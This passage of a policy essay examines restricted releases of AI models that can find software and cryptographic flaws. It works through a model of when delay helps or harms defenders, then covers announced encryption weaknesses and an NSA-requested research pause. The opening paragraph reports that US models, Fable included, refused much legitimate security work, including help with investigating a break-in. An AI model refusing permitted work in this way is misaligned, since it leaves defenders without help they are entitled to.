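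The senators also mentioned Hugging Face, which had to use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because American models refused to help. They suggested that US companies might be making their models too cautious out of fear of the government. The June order can't be the whole explanation, because Fable refused a great deal of legitimate work before it. But the order did lead to a stricter filter, and developers now know they can lose eighteen days of sales if their model helps someone fix code.

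Customer checks like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose would avoid many of these refusals. Access to Mythos 5 works roughly this way, as does OpenAI's registration system. But defenders have to register before they need the model, and a hospital with no security staff is unlikely to have registered before an attack begins.

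## Calculating when a delay helps and when it harms

Keeping a strong model from a hospital is worthwhile only if it also keeps the model from enough attackers. How many is enough depends on how quickly each side can act. Since the early 2000s, economists have analysed the similar problem of how long someone who knows about a software flaw should keep it secret.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

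Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study the "protected period", the time a software maker has to patch a flaw before a public body discloses it. Because a software maker doesn't bear all of its customers' losses, it usually takes longer to write the patch than is best for society. The public body can speed up the work by shortening the period. The length of the period therefore affects how quickly people fix the flaw as well as how soon attackers learn of it. A restriction on an AI model with no end date puts no such pressure on the people responsible for fixing software.

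*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) examines companies that pay for reports of flaws and pass them on to their own clients, much as a restricted release gives selected partners an advantage. An unregulated company of this kind almost always does worse than CERT, an organisation that sends free advisories to everybody. This is because the company can profit from leaks, which harm people who aren't clients and so give them a reason to sign up. The parallel isn't exact, since a leak would embarrass an AI developer, but a developer that sells security tools does benefit when people without them feel unsafe.

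Choi, Fershtman and Gandal point out in *Network Security* that disclosing a flaw through an update also opens a patch gap. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software makers, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. The update saves the hacker most of the work if searching is hard, but little if it is easy. With AI, searching is easy for attackers who already have an equivalent model, so it matters how many attackers have one.

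### A simple illustration

The repair rates in this illustrative calculation are invented. Suppose a new AI model makes finding and fixing flaws much faster. Its developer can release it to everyone today or restrict it for some months.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Length of the restriction | 6 months |
| s | Share of systems whose defenders have access | 20% or 80% |
| f | Rate of repair with the model | Half of the remaining flaws every 3 months |
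| g | Rate of repair without it | Half of the remaining flaws every 12 months |
| a | Share of attackers who already have an equivalent | To be compared with the break-even share |

After t months of repair at rate f, the share of flaws still open is exp(−ft). After six months, a quarter of the flaws are still open with the model, compared with 71% without it.

The measure of harm is exposure, the average number of months an attacker can exploit a flaw. If the developer releases the model to everyone, all attackers can start immediately and all defenders repair at rate f. Exposure is then 1/f, or 4.3 months.

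Under a restriction, attackers without an equivalent model have to wait until month L. By then, defenders have fixed some of the flaws, and they fix the rest at the fast rate. Compared with open release, the gain for each delayed attacker is:

gain = [1 − s·exp(−fL) − (1 − s)·exp(−gL)] ÷ f

An attacker who already has an equivalent model doesn't have to wait. Systems with access are no worse off against this attacker than under open release, but the others repair more slowly for L months, which adds:

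loss = (1 − s)·(1 − exp(−gL))·(1/g − 1/f)

The restriction helps if (1 − a)·gain is greater than a·loss. The break-even value of a is therefore gain ÷ (gain + loss).

| | 20% of systems have access | 80% of systems have access |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to a delayed attacker | 2.7 months | 1.5 months |
| Exposure to an equipped attacker | 7.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Gain per delayed attacker | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
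| Loss per equipped attacker | 3.0 months | 0.8 months |
| Break-even share of equipped attackers | 35% | 79% |

Suppose there are 100 attackers and half of them already have an equivalent model. If 20% of systems have access, the restriction saves 50 × 1.7 = 85 months of exposure and adds 50 × 3.0 = 150, so it does more harm than good. If 80% have access, it saves 145 and adds 40. Wider access helps in two ways, because defenders fix more flaws before the delayed attackers arrive and fewer systems are left with slow repairs. (This assumes that the extra partners don't leak the model.)

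The length of the restriction has much less effect on the break-even share:

| Systems with access | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| 50% | 58% | 54% | 49% |
| 80% | 82% | 79% | 74% |

A longer restriction increases both the gain and the loss, so their ratio changes slowly. But a developer also has to decide when to end it. Extending the restriction by a few days reduces the exposure to delayed attackers in proportion to the repairs that defenders make in those days. It increases the exposure to equipped attackers in proportion to the repairs that excluded defenders could have made with the model. The break-even share for continuing is therefore the current speed of repair divided by the speed if everyone had the model.

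With 80% access, the break-even share starts at 85%. It falls to 69% after six months and 50% after twelve, because by then the partners have fixed most of their own flaws and two-thirds of the remaining flaws are in the systems of those without access. Meanwhile, more attackers get an equivalent as other developers catch up. The restriction should end when the share of attackers who have one reaches the break-even share.

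If nobody has access, the break-even share is g/f, or 25% here. That was roughly the situation under the June 2026 order, when other models could already do what Amazon had demonstrated. The encryption controls were even worse for users. Withholding strong encryption from customers delayed no eavesdroppers, so a was 100%.

### How much the repair rates matter

A three-month half-life may be too optimistic for volunteer maintainers. By early November, maintainers had probably fixed at most 39% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by late May, which implies a half-life of at least seven and a half months. Using seven and a half months instead of three raises the break-even share from 35% to 69% when 20% of systems have access.

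A restriction is easier to justify when excluded defenders would have repaired flaws slowly even with the model, because they lose less by not having it. In the extreme case, a hospital with nobody to operate the model would fix flaws just as slowly with access as without it, so it loses nothing by being excluded. The case against restriction is strongest for excluded defenders who would have used the model well, such as a foreign bank with its own security team.

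### What the calculation leaves out

Attackers can learn from patches during the restriction. Suppose 10% of attackers have an equivalent model, and another 30% can use a weaker one to turn a published patch into an exploit. Then 40% of attackers can exploit flaws on systems where users haven't installed the published patch. That is above the break-even share when 20% of systems have access, although the restriction still delays the 30% from exploiting flaws that nobody has patched yet.

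Attackers also differ in how much damage they can do. Imagine nine criminals and one government that would do ten times as much damage as each criminal. If only the government has the capability, one attacker in ten is equipped, but it accounts for 10/19, or 53%, of the potential damage. Counting attackers would make the restriction look worthwhile when it wasn't.

Some damage lasts longer than the restriction. The weak options left over from export-grade encryption endangered users for about fifteen years, which could outweigh a gain of a month or two. Published model weights cannot be recalled, so failing to restrict them can also do lasting harm. The calculation does not include new flaws that programmers introduce in the meantime.

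Supporters of long denial would raise a more basic objection, that the calculation gives no value to delay itself. If defenders fixed nothing during the restriction, it would show no gain, because the delayed attackers would find as many flaws in month six as they would have on the first day. Anyone who values delay for its own sake should add a separate benefit for it.

### Cryptographic weaknesses with a known remedy

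Defenders can protect themselves against the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 by switching to the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. They don't need to see the attack to do this. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026) set out in October which older methods need replacing and with what.

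Defenders work just as fast without the secret, so g equals f and the loss is zero. Withholding the attack therefore helps as long as at least one attacker doesn't have it. This is a much easier case than Mythos Preview, where excluded defenders had to work without a useful tool.

The gain still depends on how fast organisations switch. Suppose half of the remaining systems switch every two years. If attackers learn the secret after six months, only 16% of those systems will have switched, compared with half if they learn it after two years. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking ability is not a reliable guide here, because the lag is measured from a model's release and the models that found these weaknesses are still unreleased.

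The official deadlines allow even more time. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that US federal agencies are supposed to adopt the new key-agreement methods by 2030 and the new digital signatures by 2031. NIST will not disallow the old public-key methods until after 2035. NIST published those dates in late October, before the public warning.

Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. In its notice of 2 December, the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). For those messages, keeping the decryption method secret helps only if their contents stop mattering before attackers learn it.

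### Whether to name the algorithms

The companies are withholding the names of the affected algorithms as well as their methods. Without the names, an organisation with thousands of systems will find it harder to decide which to replace first. Suppose it would take 24 months to switch half of them if it knew the names, but takes 30 months without them. If everyone equally lacks this information, the break-even share is g/f = 24/30, or 80%. Withholding the names is then worthwhile only if fewer than 80% of attackers, weighted by the damage they could do, already have the attack.

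This overstates the case for secrecy, since it assumes that naming an algorithm would give every attacker a working attack. A name is only a hint, although hints are more dangerous than they used to be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in 60 hours for about $100,000. Many governments could afford a similar search if they knew where to look. Anthropic published the attack because HAWK was not protecting any production systems.

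Attackers already have some hints about which encryption methods are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume weakness in "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", the two main families of public-key methods. His advice is sensible for defenders but doesn't establish that both families are weak. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies didn't say whether their statement applies to elliptic curves, which secure Bitcoin transactions. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that NSA guidance for the most sensitive US networks also lists encryption methods to find and remove, including some that are common on websites. But the guidance covers every method the government hasn't approved, so the list doesn't single out the weak ones.

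Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the lack of solid information is causing panic, which is "an expensive way to do major IT upgrades". He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. The cryptographers could tell a hospital which systems to deal with first without publishing an attack, though each additional person briefed makes a leak more likely.

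### What officials said

On 2 December, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, jointly stated that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. In its own notice the same day, the NSA described "a significant threat" and told operators of the most sensitive networks to accelerate their switch immediately. The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because a threat can be significant without being immediate and because the NSA was counting the discoveries together with the older danger from quantum computers.

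Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave the clearest confirmation. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain a national security matter. If he is right, embassies and defence firms have more reason to hurry than ordinary bank customers, who have little to fear for now.

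He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Older equipment and specialised systems will therefore probably be slower to switch. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that it isn't optional.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it was referring to research that Anthropic had reported. That research was probably a set of public papers, released three days earlier, about a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the standards, so NIST's statement is less reassuring about the secret weaknesses than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI say those weaknesses are unrelated to the papers and don't affect the standards, but outsiders can't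 check this.

The companies have not said how much computing power an attack would take, exactly when they discovered the weaknesses or whether they found the same ones. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that was two days before the companies identified themselves as the source of the warning. Above all, nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether another country already has the attack. Two American companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third discovery would not be surprising.

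### Pausing the research

The government has also restricted the search for new weaknesses. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays Reuters' finding that Anthropic paused its work in October and Google in November. If the discoveries prompted the first pause, the NSA knew of the danger at least a month before it warned the public. Withholding an attack does defenders little harm in this case, but they will keep migrating at the old pace if the warning is withheld too.

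The NSA is considering permanent rules too. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these could require security clearances for researchers and give the agency a first look at important findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that they might limit customers' use of commercial AI to look for weaknesses. The agency could then use a weakness for spying before it allowed anyone to warn the public. Foreign governments and companies would have good reason to count the NSA among the attackers who are already equipped.

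Soghoian thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies want to continue the work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. A pause might still be useful if American discoveries were likely to leak or be stolen. It might also gain a little time before anyone finds a practical attack, if other countries are well behind.

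But a pause also stops researchers from testing the replacements. The two main US post-quantum standards belong to the same mathematical family, lattice cryptography, and the backup method for exchanging keys is unfinished (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026). If someone discovered a serious weakness in lattices in 2031, organisations that had just spent years switching would have to start again, possibly without a finished alternative. Finding such a weakness now would be far less disruptive. In July, after the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", or code-breaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). He reasoned that cryptographers were already replacing the old methods and would gain real confidence in any new ones that survived.
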